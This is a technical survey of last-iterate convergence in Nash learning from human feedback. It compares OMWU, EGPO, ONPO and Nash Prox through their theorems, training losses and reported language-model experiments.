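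Four responses are enough to bring the stall back. Let each response stand for a pair of moves, one for each role in Cai and colleagues' game. When two responses meet, they play both roles against each other, and the win probability is one half plus half the net payoff. The payoff is a sum of one term per role, so OMWU from a uniform start keeps the choices for the two roles independent. Self-play then reproduces the two-player run exactly, with half the step size and the same duality gap. For δ = 0.01, the probabilities that the row response wins are:

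| | against f | against g | against h | against k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| **g** | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.75 |
| **h** | 0.755 | 0.255 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **k** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

The equilibrium closest to the uniform policy gives f about 49% and g about 50%, and divides the remaining 1% between h and k. Because h and k beat f about three times out of four, their small share keeps f from winning more than half the time against the equilibrium policy.

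From a uniform start, g does well against h and k, so it takes over and they fade. Response f beats g, but only by half a percentage point, and its log-odds against g rise by just 0.005η per step. All the while h and k keep losing to g, until their combined probability is around e⁻⁶⁹. When f finally overtakes g, h and k begin to win again, but they need about as long to come back as they spent fading. With small steps, this leaves f with 91% of the probability after about 1,000/η updates. Response h then beats the policy 71% of the time, and the duality gap is 0.43, up from 0.25 at the start. With δ ten times smaller, the same thing happens about ten times later. (Since the game has a full-support equilibrium, Chen and colleagues' theorem applies to it. The factor n²/p⁶ in their burn-in time is about 10¹⁵, ample room for the stall.)

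Cai and colleagues attribute the stall to a lack of forgetting. The logits of OMWU are sums of all past payoffs, so h and k can return only after later payoffs offset a long record of losses. They conjecture that shrinking the step size during training would not help, because the policy would only change direction more slowly. The Euclidean version of the optimistic update does forget, because a probability that has reached zero goes no lower and can recover at once. Its last iterate has a duality gap of order 1/√T in every game, with a constant that depends only on the size of the game. Wei and colleagues also found it generally faster than OMWU in their experiments. But it has to project each new point back onto the set of probability distributions, which Zhou and colleagues consider intractable for a neural network.

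A KL penalty also reduces the influence of old payoffs. In the regularized game, each update multiplies the old logits by 1 − ηβ, so payoffs from much more than 1/(ηβ) steps ago have little effect. EGPO can therefore have a guarantee for the original game that holds for every preference matrix. On the game with f, g, h and k, the sharper version of its bound guarantees a gap of 0.1 after about 200 updates, whatever the value of δ. Chen and colleagues' comparison table makes OMWU look better, because it lists OMWU as needing on the order of log(1/ε) steps to reach a gap of ε and EGPO as needing on the order of 1/ε. But the table omits constants that depend on the game, and when δ is small, those constants determine which method reaches the gap first.

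### Choosing a better checkpoint

If the last policy may be a bad one, a developer could deploy another from the same run. Choosing one at random doesn't help much. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) studies the expected gap of a policy drawn at random from the first T. For OMWU, no guarantee that covers all two-move games can shrink faster than 1/log T, so it could at best halve between a thousand steps and a million.

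In a May 2026 paper on why OMWU is slow, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in two-move games with a full-support equilibrium, the best of the first T policies has a duality gap of at most order √(log T / T), improving on the earlier bound of T^(−1/6). The result also holds for the four-response game above, since the gaps are the same. To use it, however, a developer has to identify the best checkpoint, which means searching, for each checkpoint, for an opponent that beats it.

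As with the two wordings of c, a checkpoint with a small gap need not be close to the Nash policy. For any T, Lazarsfeld and colleagues also construct a two-move game in which every policy up to step T stays at least 1/9 away from the Nash policy in KL divergence.

### An exponential bound beside a polynomial one

The same paper identifies two causes of slow convergence when the equilibrium is unique and has full support. Payoffs may respond only weakly when the policy is away from equilibrium, which the constant C_A measures in Chen and colleagues' theorem. The run may also pass close to the edge of the set of policies, where some responses are so rare that the policy hardly moves. A response's probability can become exponentially small in 1/p but no smaller, because π*(y) log(1/π(y)) cannot exceed the cross-entropy between the Nash policy and π, which stays bounded during the run.

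Their linear rate is correspondingly small. It contains the term exp(−2Λ/p), where Λ is the cross-entropy between the equilibrium and the starting point, summed over both players. For the original three responses and a uniform start, this term is about 3 × 10⁻¹². They improve on Wei and colleagues by removing a large factor in front of the exponential, and they prove a lower bound in which the rate is also exponentially small in 1/p.

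As stated, this lower bound is compatible with the result of Chen and colleagues, whose constants are polynomial in 1/p. The lower bound uses a game chosen after the number of steps T is fixed, and it holds only up to step T. Because the probability of a winning response grows exponentially, a response that has fallen to probability e^(−1/p) needs a number of steps proportional to 1/p, not e^(1/p), to become common again. A rate that has to hold from the first step must allow for the slowest part of the run, whereas Chen and colleagues' rate applies only after a burn-in, which can include that part.

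### Convergence without uniqueness

Adding the bad response d to the three-way cycle with three indistinguishable wordings of c gives a game with infinitely many Nash policies, none of which has full support, so neither linear rate applies. This game is a simplified but fairly realistic model of a prompt. Orabona's June 2026 theorem still guarantees convergence.

The hard step in the proof rules out a limit policy π̄ that leaves out a response that would beat it. Near such a policy, the probability of the missing response grows by at least a fixed factor at every step. Each of these steps uses up an amount of KL divergence proportional to that probability, and the total available over the run is finite, so the probabilities of the missing response over these steps have a finite sum. Since only this probability can push the run away from π̄, a run that comes close enough would have to stay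 close. But then the probability of the missing response would keep growing by at least a fixed factor forever, which is impossible.

Cai and colleagues' lower bound does not conflict with this. OMWU converges in each game, but no single timetable holds for all games.

It is less clear how new the theorem is for preference games. Orabona presents it as the first such result for smooth convex-concave problems in general, which include matrix games. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) credits a 2021 paper by Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos with proving convergence in two-player zero-sum games, and Cai and colleagues say that result does not require a unique equilibrium.

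In October 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues added a linear rate for harmonic games that does not require a unique equilibrium. Their definition requires a full-support equilibrium, and they show that any two-player zero-sum game with one is harmonic, so a preference game is harmonic exactly when it has a full-support Nash policy. Their theorem covers the same games as Chen and colleagues' theorem, including the three wordings of c, and excludes any game with a response like d. The two theorems also agree on which equilibrium the run approaches.

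For preference games, it adds the extragradient update. Without any penalty, extragradient also converges at a linear rate whenever a full-support equilibrium exists, with no burn-in. However, the rate constant depends on the game and the starting policy in a way the theorem doesn't specify, and the step size must be very small. The limit on η is at most 1/880, while Chen and colleagues allow any η below 1. Near the equilibrium of the three-response example, OMWU needs about 230 steps to reduce the divergence tenfold when η is close to 1, and about 180 million when η is 1/880.

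## From the tabular update to a training loss for a language model

The convergence theorems assume that an algorithm can compute Pπ and add a multiple of it to a list of logits. Neither step works with a language model. Pπ has one entry for every possible response, about 10⁴⁵ for ten-token responses, and each entry is an average over all the opponent's possible responses. The logit of one response also can't be adjusted separately, because the same weights produce the probability of every response.

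One could estimate a single entry by sampling opposing responses and collecting votes, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that an estimate accurate to within 0.1 requires more than 100 votes. They criticize Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), an earlier method, for relying on such estimates.

EGPO and ONPO work with pairs of responses instead. In a language model, the log-probability of a complete response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so log(π(y)/π(y′)) is easy to compute for any two responses. For a tabular policy, this log-ratio is θ_y − θ_y′. A loss can push such log-ratios towards the values the tabular update would give them, and the noise in individual votes then averages out over training.

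### One vote per pair

The loss comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023 for training on a fixed set of comparisons. Let

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)),

which measures how far training has shifted the odds between two responses. IPO draws both responses from some policy μ, asks for one vote, and calls the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. The loss is

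E[ (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2β))² ].

The target 1/(2β) is the same for every pair, however close the contest. The margins enter through upsets. If y beats y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′), the loss pulls h(y, y′) towards 1/(2β) that often and towards −1/(2β) the rest of the time. Averaging over the vote gives

(h(y, y′) − A(y, y′)/β)² + a term that does not depend on the policy,

where A(y, y′) is the margin, as before. A response that wins 60% of the time gets a target of 0.1/β.

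This is still a comparison between two responses, whereas the tabular update needs each response's win rate against a whole policy. Write h(y, y′) as u(y) − u(y′). Expanding the square, the only term that involves both the policy being trained and the votes is proportional to the average of h(y, y′)A(y, y′). When y and y′ are independent draws from μ, skew-symmetry turns that average into

2 Σ μ(y) u(y) (Aμ)_y.

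Replacing A(y, y′) with (Aμ)_y − (Aμ)_y′ gives the same sum, because μᵀAμ = 0. So the loss has the same gradient as one whose targets are true differences in win rate against μ. Each response in a pair also serves as a sampled opponent for the other, so one vote per pair is enough to estimate this gradient. At the minimum, θ = θ_ref + Pμ/β up to a constant, which is the best reply to μ in the regularized game.

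Calandriello and colleagues made the method *online* by drawing the pairs from the policy being trained. Training does not differentiate through the sampling, so at each step μ is a fixed copy of the current policy. A policy at which the gradient is zero is a best reply to itself and therefore the regularized equilibrium. They also proved that the expected gradient is the same as in self-play, where the policy follows the gradient of its regularized payoff against a frozen copy of itself.

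### EGPO as two gradient steps

EGPO's second half-step measures payoffs against the trial policy π′ but updates the logits from θ_t. Zhou and colleagues therefore separate the two roles that μ plays in IPO. Pairs (y, y′) come from a distribution ρ, and opponents come from μ:

L(θ; ρ, μ) = E over (y, y′) from ρ of [ (h(y, y′) − ((Pμ)_y − (Pμ)_y′)/β)² ].

For a tabular policy, the quantity inside the square is the difference between two entries of the vector

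d = θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β.

Let 1_y be the vector with a one in position y and zeros elsewhere. The loss is then the average of (dᵀ(1_y − 1_y′))², and differentiating with μ and ρ held fixed gives

∇L = 2Σ(ρ)d, where Σ(ρ) = E[(1_y − 1_y′)(1_y − 1_y′)ᵀ].

The tabular half-step is θ ← θ − ηβd, so the gradient would match it if Σ(ρ) did nothing but rescale d. Drawing y and y′ independently and uniformly achieves this. With n possible responses, the products 1_y1_yᵀ and 1_y′1_y′ᵀ each average to the identity matrix divided by n, and the cross terms average to a matrix whose entries are all equal. That matrix only adds a constant to every logit, so

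∇L = (4/n)d + a constant.

A gradient step of length ηβn/4 is therefore exactly one half-step of EGPO. A step from θ_t with μ = π_t gives the trial policy π′, and a second step from θ_t with μ = π′ gives the next policy. The factor n compensates for each pair involving only two of the n logits.

The one-vote trick no longer works because pairs and opponents now come from different distributions. Zhou and colleagues instead draw a third response y″ from μ and compare both y and y′ with it. The target becomes the difference between the two results, divided by β. Because the gradient is linear in the target, using an unbiased estimate of the target doesn't change the average gradient. The estimate is noisy, though: with single votes and β = 0.1, it is always −10, 0 or 10, even for two responses that do equally well against μ.

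Several other methods fit the same template, as Zhou and colleagues show:

| Method | Pairs from | Opponents from |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play, as mirror descent | uniform distribution | current policy |
| Online IPO | current policy | current policy |
| Nash-MD (the original NLHF algorithm) | uniform distribution | geometric mixture of current and reference policies |
| EGPO, trial step | uniform distribution | current policy |
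| EGPO, real step | uniform distribution | trial policy |

Horwitz and colleagues chose the IPO loss for their own games because this separation lets them change how the loss treats opponents without changing how training samples pairs. They call Σ(ρ) a preconditioner, a matrix that changes the direction and speed of a step but not the point where the steps stop.

### Uniform pairs of sentences

The equivalence depends on uniform sampling, and a uniformly random string of tokens is almost always gibberish. Tiapkin and colleagues object that this makes the scheme impractical when the actions are sentences. Zhou and colleagues agree that it can't be done literally, so they redefine the response space as the set of *meaningful* responses to the prompt. They approximate uniform sampling from this set by sampling from the current model with top-k 10 and temperature 2. Top-k 10 restricts each token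 to the ten most likely candidates. Temperature 2 takes the square root of their relative probabilities, so a response that was a million times less likely than another becomes roughly a thousand times less likely. The resulting distribution is flatter than the model's own, but far from uniform.

To see what non-uniform pairs do, suppose that ρ draws both responses from the current policy π. The gradient for response y is then

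4π(y)(d_y − the average of d under π).

Each response's logit now moves in proportion to the response's probability, so a rare winning response recovers more slowly. Starting from a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶ doubles the recovery time under the tabular update, but here it makes recovery take about a million times as long, ignoring the KL penalty. Sampling pairs uniformly removes this effect, and sampling them from a flattened version of the model reduces it.

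The gradient is zero at the regularized equilibrium for any ρ. If ρ can produce every pair and μ is the current policy, the gradient is zero nowhere else. However, the proof of the linear rate assumes that Σ(ρ) only rescales, so that rate is not guaranteed for every ρ. Top-k sampling also excludes some responses, so the loss places no direct constraint on them.

The language-model runs depart from the theorem through two further approximations. First, Zhou and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so the update was not a plain gradient step of length ηβn/4. Second, a network's responses share parameters. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the weights, a small gradient step changes the log-probabilities by a multiple of −JJᵀΣ(ρ)d. JJᵀ has no effect beyond a constant in a tabular policy, but in a network,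 raising the probability of one response also changes that of similar ones. Zhou and colleagues list the tabular derivation among their limitations.

### ONPO's two fits

ONPO has no reference penalty, and it gets each new policy by minimizing a loss instead of taking a step along its gradient. For any two responses, the exact look-ahead policy π_t and its base π′_t satisfy

log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′)) − log(π′_t(y)/π′_t(y′)) = η((Pπ_(t−1))_y − (Pπ_(t−1))_y′).

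This is the IPO condition with π′_t as the anchor and η in place of 1/β. Zhang and colleagues draw the pairs from π_(t−1), the same policy that supplies the opponents, so the one-vote trick applies. With g_t(π, y, y′) for the left-hand side at a candidate policy π, the loss is

E[ (g_t(π, y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)² ].

Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy π_t and have the preference model pick a winner in each.
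2. Fit π′_(t+1) by minimizing the loss on these pairs, with π′_t as the anchor.
3. Fit π_(t+1) on the same pairs, with the new π′_(t+1) as the anchor.

Both fits use one batch of votes, which is the reduction in data that the optimistic method is meant to provide. But each fit is a separate minimization, so ONPO is a *nested optimization*, in which every update of the outer algorithm requires an inner training run.

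Chen et al. and Zhou et al. both criticize nested optimization, which they find in most earlier NLHF methods. If the inner run stops early, it leaves an error, the next update starts from the wrong policy, and the errors can accumulate. A longer run reduces the error but takes more compute. Chen et al. list OMWU as needing a single gradient step and ONPO as needing nested optimization, but the two have the same tabular update and differ only in implementation. For a tabular policy with uniform pairs, even that difference disappears, because the gradient of ONPO's loss is 4/n times the distance to the solution and one step of size n/4 reaches it exactly.

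When pairs come from the current policy, the choice is less one-sided than the criticism suggests. The loss has the same minimizer for every ρ that can produce all pairs, but its gradient depends heavily on ρ. ONPO can therefore use ordinary samples from the model if it finishes the fit, and EGPO can stop after one step if its samples are uniform. Neither condition holds for a language model. In the reported runs, ONPO made two passes over the data for the base policy and one for the look-ahead policy with Llama-3, and one and two respectively with Mistral.

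The reported runs also chose pairs differently from the derivation. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and a tournament between them picked a winner and a loser. The derivation needs random pairs because the margin between two responses enters the loss through how often the weaker one wins. A tournament removes most of these upsets, so the loss trains the model toward nearly the full shift of η/2 between the best and worst responses, whatever the true margin.

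### A step size of 100

ONPO's theorems limit η to 1/2 for the average policy and 1/8 for the last policy. Zhang and colleagues chose η = 100 after searching values from 10 to 200, and they reported a sensitivity test over values from about 67 to 200. Even the lowest value in that test is more than 130 times the first limit and more than 500 times the second.

The policy would not settle under exact updates of this size. In the three-response game, starting from the uniform policy with η = 100, ONPO's first update would put more than 99.9% of the probability on a, and its second would put more than 99.9% on c.

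Small steps would have been little use in these experiments, however. Win rates differ by at most one, so three exact iterations at η = 1/2 could change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e², or about 7. At η = 1/8, this limit would be about 1.6. Training a language model this way means making a few large updates instead of the many small ones the theorems describe.

η = 100 may work in practice because the fits stop long before they reach their targets. To reach the target of η/2 = 50, the model would have to make the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's e⁵⁰ times what it is under the anchor. One or two passes at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ may fall far short of that. At the start of the first fit, g_t is zero and the gradient is −η times the gradient of g_t, so η sets its size but not its direction. With an optimizer that rescales gradients,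 the early part of the fit would hardly depend on η, which would be consistent with the good results that Zhang and colleagues report throughout their sweep. If the fits do stop early, the learning rate and the number of passes determine how far the policy moves, and the runs are not evidence for or against the theorems.

### Plain self-play with shared parameters

Few convergence results for NLHF cover policies whose parameters are shared. *Nash Mirror Prox* was an algorithm for updates made directly on the policy, but the revised version of the paper, now called *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyses gradient steps on the parameters themselves. (Another way past the tabular assumption is to consider a finite list of candidate policies, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) does.)

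Tiapkin and colleagues begin with self-play policy gradient, in which the model samples two responses, gets a vote between them, and is updated to make the winner more likely, with a correction for the KL penalty. They point out that this is online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues had shown that the two have the same gradient on average, and the revised paper notes that the gradients also match on each sample, except for a constant factor and the clipping of extreme values.

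The measure of progress is the most an opponent can gain against the policy in the regularized game. The main assumptions involve three constants:

- G limits how fast the policy changes with its parameters: the ℓ₁ distance between two policies is at most G times the distance between their parameters.
- L limits how fast the gradient changes.
- m ensures that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best reply: the squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the opponent's possible gain, up to an approximation error.

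The last condition is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It replaces convexity, which fails once parameters are shared. If βm ≥ G², each exact gradient step with step size 1/(2L) multiplies the opponent's possible gain by at most 1 − m/(4L), until the gain reaches a floor set by the approximation error.

The condition βm ≥ G² is included because each gradient step changes the opponent as well as the policy. The step improves the policy against the opponent it has just faced, but the best reply changes with the opponent. G limits how much the opponent changes, and m and β control how much the step improves the policy.

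For a tabular policy with n responses, G² is 1/2 and m is at most β/n near the equilibrium, so the condition requires β to be at least √(n/2). This minimum is about 1.2 for three responses and 7 for a hundred, well above the β = 0.1 that Zhou and colleagues used to train their language models.

Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is a real limit or an artefact of the proof, and note that updates made directly on the policy do not need it. Exact gradients do not need it either near the equilibrium of a tabular game. There, if δ is the deviation in logits and M = diag(π_β) − π_βπ_βᵀ, a small step changes δ in the direction −βMδ + MAMδ. The first term shrinks δ for any positive β. The second is the rotation, which is perpendicular to δ because A is skew-symmetric, so small enough steps converge. This argument does not cover policies far from equilibrium or neural networks.

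Noise can also require the batch size to grow during training. On a fixed objective, gradient descent can use batches of constant size because shrinking the steps averages out the noise. In self-play, the noise also moves the opponent, which in the proof adds an error proportional to the step size α_t, not to its square. Progress per step is also proportional to α_t, so smaller steps don't improve the ratio of error to progress. Tiapkin and colleagues increase the batch size in proportion to the number of steps taken, while the step size falls like 1/t. They say that EGPO's analysis also implicitly requires growing batches, which is true of its published noise floor but not of the reweighted one.

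With these choices, reducing the opponent's gain to ε takes about 1/ε steps and 1/ε² votes for a tabular policy on a single prompt. For policies that share parameters across prompts, the general guarantee is 1/ε² steps and 1/ε⁴ votes, so halving ε takes sixteen times as many votes. This guarantee also assumes that every direction in parameter space noticeably changes the policy. Large networks usually have many directions that barely affect their outputs, so language models fit this assumption only loosely.

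### A second anchor

To remove the condition on β, Tiapkin and colleagues put self-play inside a proximal point loop. In round k, the policy plays the regularized game with an extra penalty of weight β/γ for moving away from π_k, the result of the previous round. The two penalties combine into one of weight

λ = β(1 + 1/γ),

measured from a geometric mixture of π_ref and π_k. Making γ small makes λ as large as the inner game needs for plain self-play to converge, whatever the value of β. The extra penalty doesn't move the final answer, because it vanishes once successive rounds agree. COMAL, by contrast, keeps only the moving anchor.

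If the inner runs leave a squared error of at most ε_in, measured on the gradient with respect to the policy, the outer loop satisfies

KL(π_β‖π_k) ≤ (1 + γ/2)^(−k) KL(π_β‖π_ref) + 2ε_in/β².

The combined method needs the same order of steps and votes as plain self-play, now for any β up to 1. That order doesn't show how many more rounds a small γ requires. By the estimate above, a tabular game with a hundred responses and β = 0.1 needs λ of about 7, which means γ ≈ 0.014. The bound then guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the divergence only after about 640 rounds, each of which is a separate training run.

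*Nash Prox*, the version they propose for language models, does away with separate rounds. It keeps a third network beside the trained model and the reference model, called the target, and updates both the model and the target after every batch:

θ ← θ − α∇L_Prox(θ),  θ_target ← (1 − κ)θ_target + κθ.

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, so the target is a moving average of recent models. The loss is IPO's with two anchors. It asks for

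β h_ref(y, y′) + β_target h_target(y, y′)

to match the result of the vote minus 1/2, where h_ref and h_target are the shifts in log-odds relative to the reference and the target, and β_target plays the role of β/γ. About 1/κ batches correspond to one proximal round. In their tests on synthetic games, they set β_target to 10β and let κ fall as 1/(0.3t + 1), so that after 100 steps the target moves only about 3% of the way towards the current model at each update.

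The xy game shows why it helps to aim for an average of past policies, even though the average isn't designed to be closer to the solution. Suppose we add to plain play a pull of strength b towards an anchor, and the anchor drifts towards the current point at a small rate κ. With small steps, the pull damps the point's rotation until the point settles where the two balance, which is always closer to the solution than the anchor is. As the anchor drifts towards the point, the distance to the solution shrinks at a rate of about κ/(1 + b²). A stronger pull damps the rotation faster, but the point settles closer to the anchor, so the anchor has less far to move.

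Nash Prox gets its inward pull from the same proximal step that extragradient approximates, but without a trial step. It needs one gradient per update and can draw its pairs from the current model, with one vote per pair. The convergence theorem does not extend to Nash Prox, because the proof keeps the anchor fixed until the inner game is nearly solved, while Nash Prox updates its target after every batch.

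## What the experiments measured

In small games with ten or a hundred responses, researchers can compute the duality gap exactly after every update and check whether the last policy converges. They cannot do this for a language model, so the language-model experiments measure win rates instead. The small games give clearer evidence for the look-ahead step.

### One step size for every method

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on random games with ten responses, drawing each win probability uniformly between 0 and 1. With exact payoffs and a tabular policy, EGPO's duality gap in the regularized game fell exponentially, as their theorem predicts. At β = 0.1, it did so with a step size about twice the largest the theorem allows.

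The natural baseline is plain mirror descent, which is EGPO without the second half-step. EGPO's lead over the baselines was largest at β = 0.01, and at larger β plain mirror descent did about as well as EGPO. Zhou and colleagues say β = 0.01 is the hardest case because it is closest to the original game, but they also ran β = 0.001, which is closer.

The step sizes explain the pattern better. At each β, every method used the same η: 0.0002 for β = 0.001, 0.02 for β = 0.01 and 0.1 for β = 0.1. Near the equilibrium, the penalty pulls a plain step towards it, and rotation at speed ω cancels a fraction ηω²/(2β) of that pull. With the look-ahead, rotation instead strengthens the pull by the same fraction. In a preference game ω² is at most 1/8, so the fraction is at most about 1% at β = 0.001, 12.5% at β = 0.01 and 6% at β = 0.1.

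In these runs, an extragradient update makes at most 1.3 times the progress of a plain one, at least near the equilibrium, and it needs two payoff measurements instead of one. In theory, EGPO's advantage is that it tolerates much longer steps, up to about η = 2 at β = 0.01. A comparison at a shared step size of 0.02 does not test this advantage.

### A tuned step size for each method

Chen and colleagues searched for the best step size for each method separately, using 100 random games and choosing the value that converged in the most games, then the one with the lowest final duality gap. They used tabular policies for games with 10 responses and a small neural network for games with 100, and set β = 0.001 for the regularized methods. Their learning rates, converted to the scale of η with their own formula, are:

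| Method | 10 responses, tabular | 100 responses, neural |
|---|---|---|
| OMWU | 3.6 | 4 |
| EGPO | 4 | 3.6 |
| Plain mirror descent with the KL penalty | 0.4 | 0.008 |

(The formula assumes a tabular policy, so the last column is only nominal.)

The two look-ahead methods ended up with nearly the same step size, while plain mirror descent needed one at least nine times smaller, as the theorems predict for a weak penalty. This is also the most direct evidence that the look-ahead allows larger steps, since EGPO and regularized mirror descent differ only in the look-ahead. OMWU's steps were several times larger than its convergence theorem allows. For the neural policy, the search picked the largest step size it tried, so a larger one might have done better.

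In the tabular games, OMWU's duality gap fell at a linear rate on every matrix, with some noise. The regularized methods' gaps levelled off at a value set by β. By the bias bound, that value is at most 0.005 with ten responses and a uniform reference policy, so the difference matters only if one needs a very small gap. OMWU also did best with the neural policy.

Most of these games have a full-support equilibrium by construction, so they are a fair test of the theorem but a poor model of preferences over responses to a prompt.

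Three methods with nested optimization (SPPO, MPO and ONPO) failed to converge in these games. ONPO failed even though its exact update is the same as OMWU's. Chen and colleagues suggest that ten inner gradient steps were too few, and the learning rates they searched support this explanation. The largest inner learning rate was 0.1. Near the uniform policy, ten steps at that rate cover at most about a third of the distance to the inner solution with 10 responses, and about 4% with 100. The search also selected η = 0.01 for ONPO, so even if ONPO had solved the inner problem exactly, each update would have moved the policy only 1/360 as far as OMWU's did. The result is evidence against running ONPO this way, but it doesn't test optimistic updates themselves.

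### One network for many games

A language model has to use the same parameters to play a different game for each prompt. Tiapkin and colleagues imitated this with a *contextual* game, in which a random 2 × 2 matrix stands in for the prompt and determines the preferences among 100 responses. A network takes the matrix as input and outputs a policy. They set β = 0.01, ran 25 random seeds and tuned each method's learning rate over five values.

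Nash Prox, which replaces the look-ahead with a slowly moving anchor, came closest to the regularized equilibrium. EGPO's two steps were not enough to stabilize training. Online direct preference optimization (DPO), which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, diverged. Every baseline's progress fluctuated.

This is the least favourable result for extragradient, though the comparison was not quite even. Nash Prox has two settings that the other methods lack, the strength of the second anchor and the speed at which it moves, and Tiapkin and colleagues studied several schedules for the speed. They also trained every method with Adam, so EGPO's half-steps did not follow its formula, which was also true in its language-model runs.

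EGPO did better in their other small experiment, on rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01 and one parameter per move. They plotted progress against gradient evaluations, which counts both of EGPO's steps. EGPO and Nash Prox both followed steadier paths than online IPO, which is plain self-play. EGPO was more effective than Nash Prox early on, but less effective later. The step size probably contributed to this change. It shrank like 1/√t, and the inward pull from a look-ahead is proportional to the square of the step size, so the pull shrank like 1/t.

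### EGPO against its own trial step

For their language-model experiment, Zhou and colleagues started from gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on example answers to make the reference policy and another on public preference data to make the preference model. They then trained with each method for ten epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, with β = 0.1 and responses of at most 64 tokens. To evaluate each checkpoint, they generated ten responses to each of 100 test prompts and scored them with the same preference model used in training. The table covers the two checkpoints of each method that did best against the reference policy.

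| Method | Win rate against the reference policy | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Plain mirror descent | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Online IPO | 66.3–66.8% | 64.8–66.2% |
| Nash-MD with policy gradients | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

If the 1,000 comparisons behind each figure are independent, the sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points. It is larger if results vary between prompts. EGPO's lead over MPO is therefore too small to show which is better, but its lead over plain mirror descent is harder to attribute to chance.

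Of the language-model experiments, the plain mirror descent run comes closest to a matched ablation. It uses the same sampling method, learning rate and optimizer as EGPO and leaves out only the second half-step. Averaged over epochs 6 to 10, with no checkpoint selection, EGPO has a win rate of 75.9% against the reference policy, compared with 71.4% for plain mirror descent, so choosing the best checkpoints doesn't explain the difference.

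A more serious objection is that Zhou and colleagues matched the runs by epoch and not by compute, although EGPO spends two training iterations on each update. Their win rates for every epoch allow a harsher comparison. Suppose that an epoch of EGPO costs as much as two epochs of plain mirror descent:

| EGPO epoch | EGPO | Plain, same epoch | Plain, twice as many epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
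| 2 | 70.3% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 66.7% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 76.9% | 70.1% | 70.7% |

EGPO is still ahead by two to six points from the second epoch on, so the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain its lead.

The lead may not come from damping a rotation. It is already seven points after one epoch, when the policy has barely left the reference and the trial policy can hardly differ from the current one, so a look-ahead should make almost no difference. For the first three epochs, the EGPO run looks much like a plain run at double speed. Zhou and colleagues' own simulations also suggest another cause, since plain mirror descent nearly matched EGPO at β = 0.1, the value used here.

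Plain mirror descent levels off lower, at around 71%. But all the methods shared one learning rate, which decayed during training, so a run that was moving too slowly would also have levelled off. A plain run with a higher learning rate would help to show whether this explains the lower plateau. So would each model's distance from the reference policy, which Zhou and colleagues do not report.

The other baselines differ from EGPO in more than the look-ahead. Online IPO is also plain self-play, but it samples pairs from the model itself, while the plain mirror descent run samples them from a flattened version of the model. Plain mirror descent beats online IPO 58–59% of the time, about as often as EGPO beats plain mirror descent. So in this experiment, how pairs were sampled mattered about as much as the second half-step.

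The theorems concern the game that the training preference model defines, so using that model as the judge is a reasonable way to measure how well a method plays the game, but not whether people would like the answers. In one of the two examples that Zhou and colleagues print, an artist asks whether it is legal to display explicit work in public. The plain mirror descent model answers that the law varies from place to place, while the EGPO model starts with "No" and warns of criminal charges. Zhou and colleagues consider it a strength that EGPO's responses point out harm and suggest a safe alternative, but these responses could equally be a sign that the judge, whose training data included safety comparisons, overrates caution.

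### ONPO on public benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained larger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct for three iterations and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for five, and used a separate preference model to pick the winning responses. GPT-4 models then served as outside judges on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model and corrects for length. Arena-Hard also compares answers with a fixed baseline's, using 500 difficult queries and no length correction. MT-Bench rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10.

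| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mistral-7B* | | | |
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 7.35 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 7.51 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 7.46 |
| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 7.68 |
| *Llama-3-8B* | | | |
| Iterative DPO | 28.3 | 31.9 | 8.34 |
| SPPO | 38.5 | 32.9 | 8.23 |
| INPO | 44.2 | 37.0 | 8.28 |
| ONPO | 48.6 | 36.4 | 8.40 |

ONPO comes first in every comparison but one of the six, Arena-Hard with Llama, where it trails INPO by 0.6 points. That gap is well within the sampling error of about two points for 500 queries. ONPO's clearest gain is its 7.5-point lead on AlpacaEval with Mistral. The Mistral model trained with ONPO averaged 55.4 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 54.6 before training, so the training did not weaken its other abilities.

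INPO is the closest baseline to ONPO, but it uses no optimistic forecast, plays the regularized game instead of the original one, and fits one policy per iteration instead of two. ONPO's second fit gives it extra training on the same votes. Zhang and colleagues report no run that removes only the forecast, so the table can't show which of these differences produced the gain.

The ONPO paper says that its results agree with ONPO's better bound on the duality gap, but after so few iterations that bound is too loose to predict anything about these runs. The benchmarks don't test for equilibrium, because they compare each model with only one fixed opponent, and a policy can do well against that opponent while losing to others.

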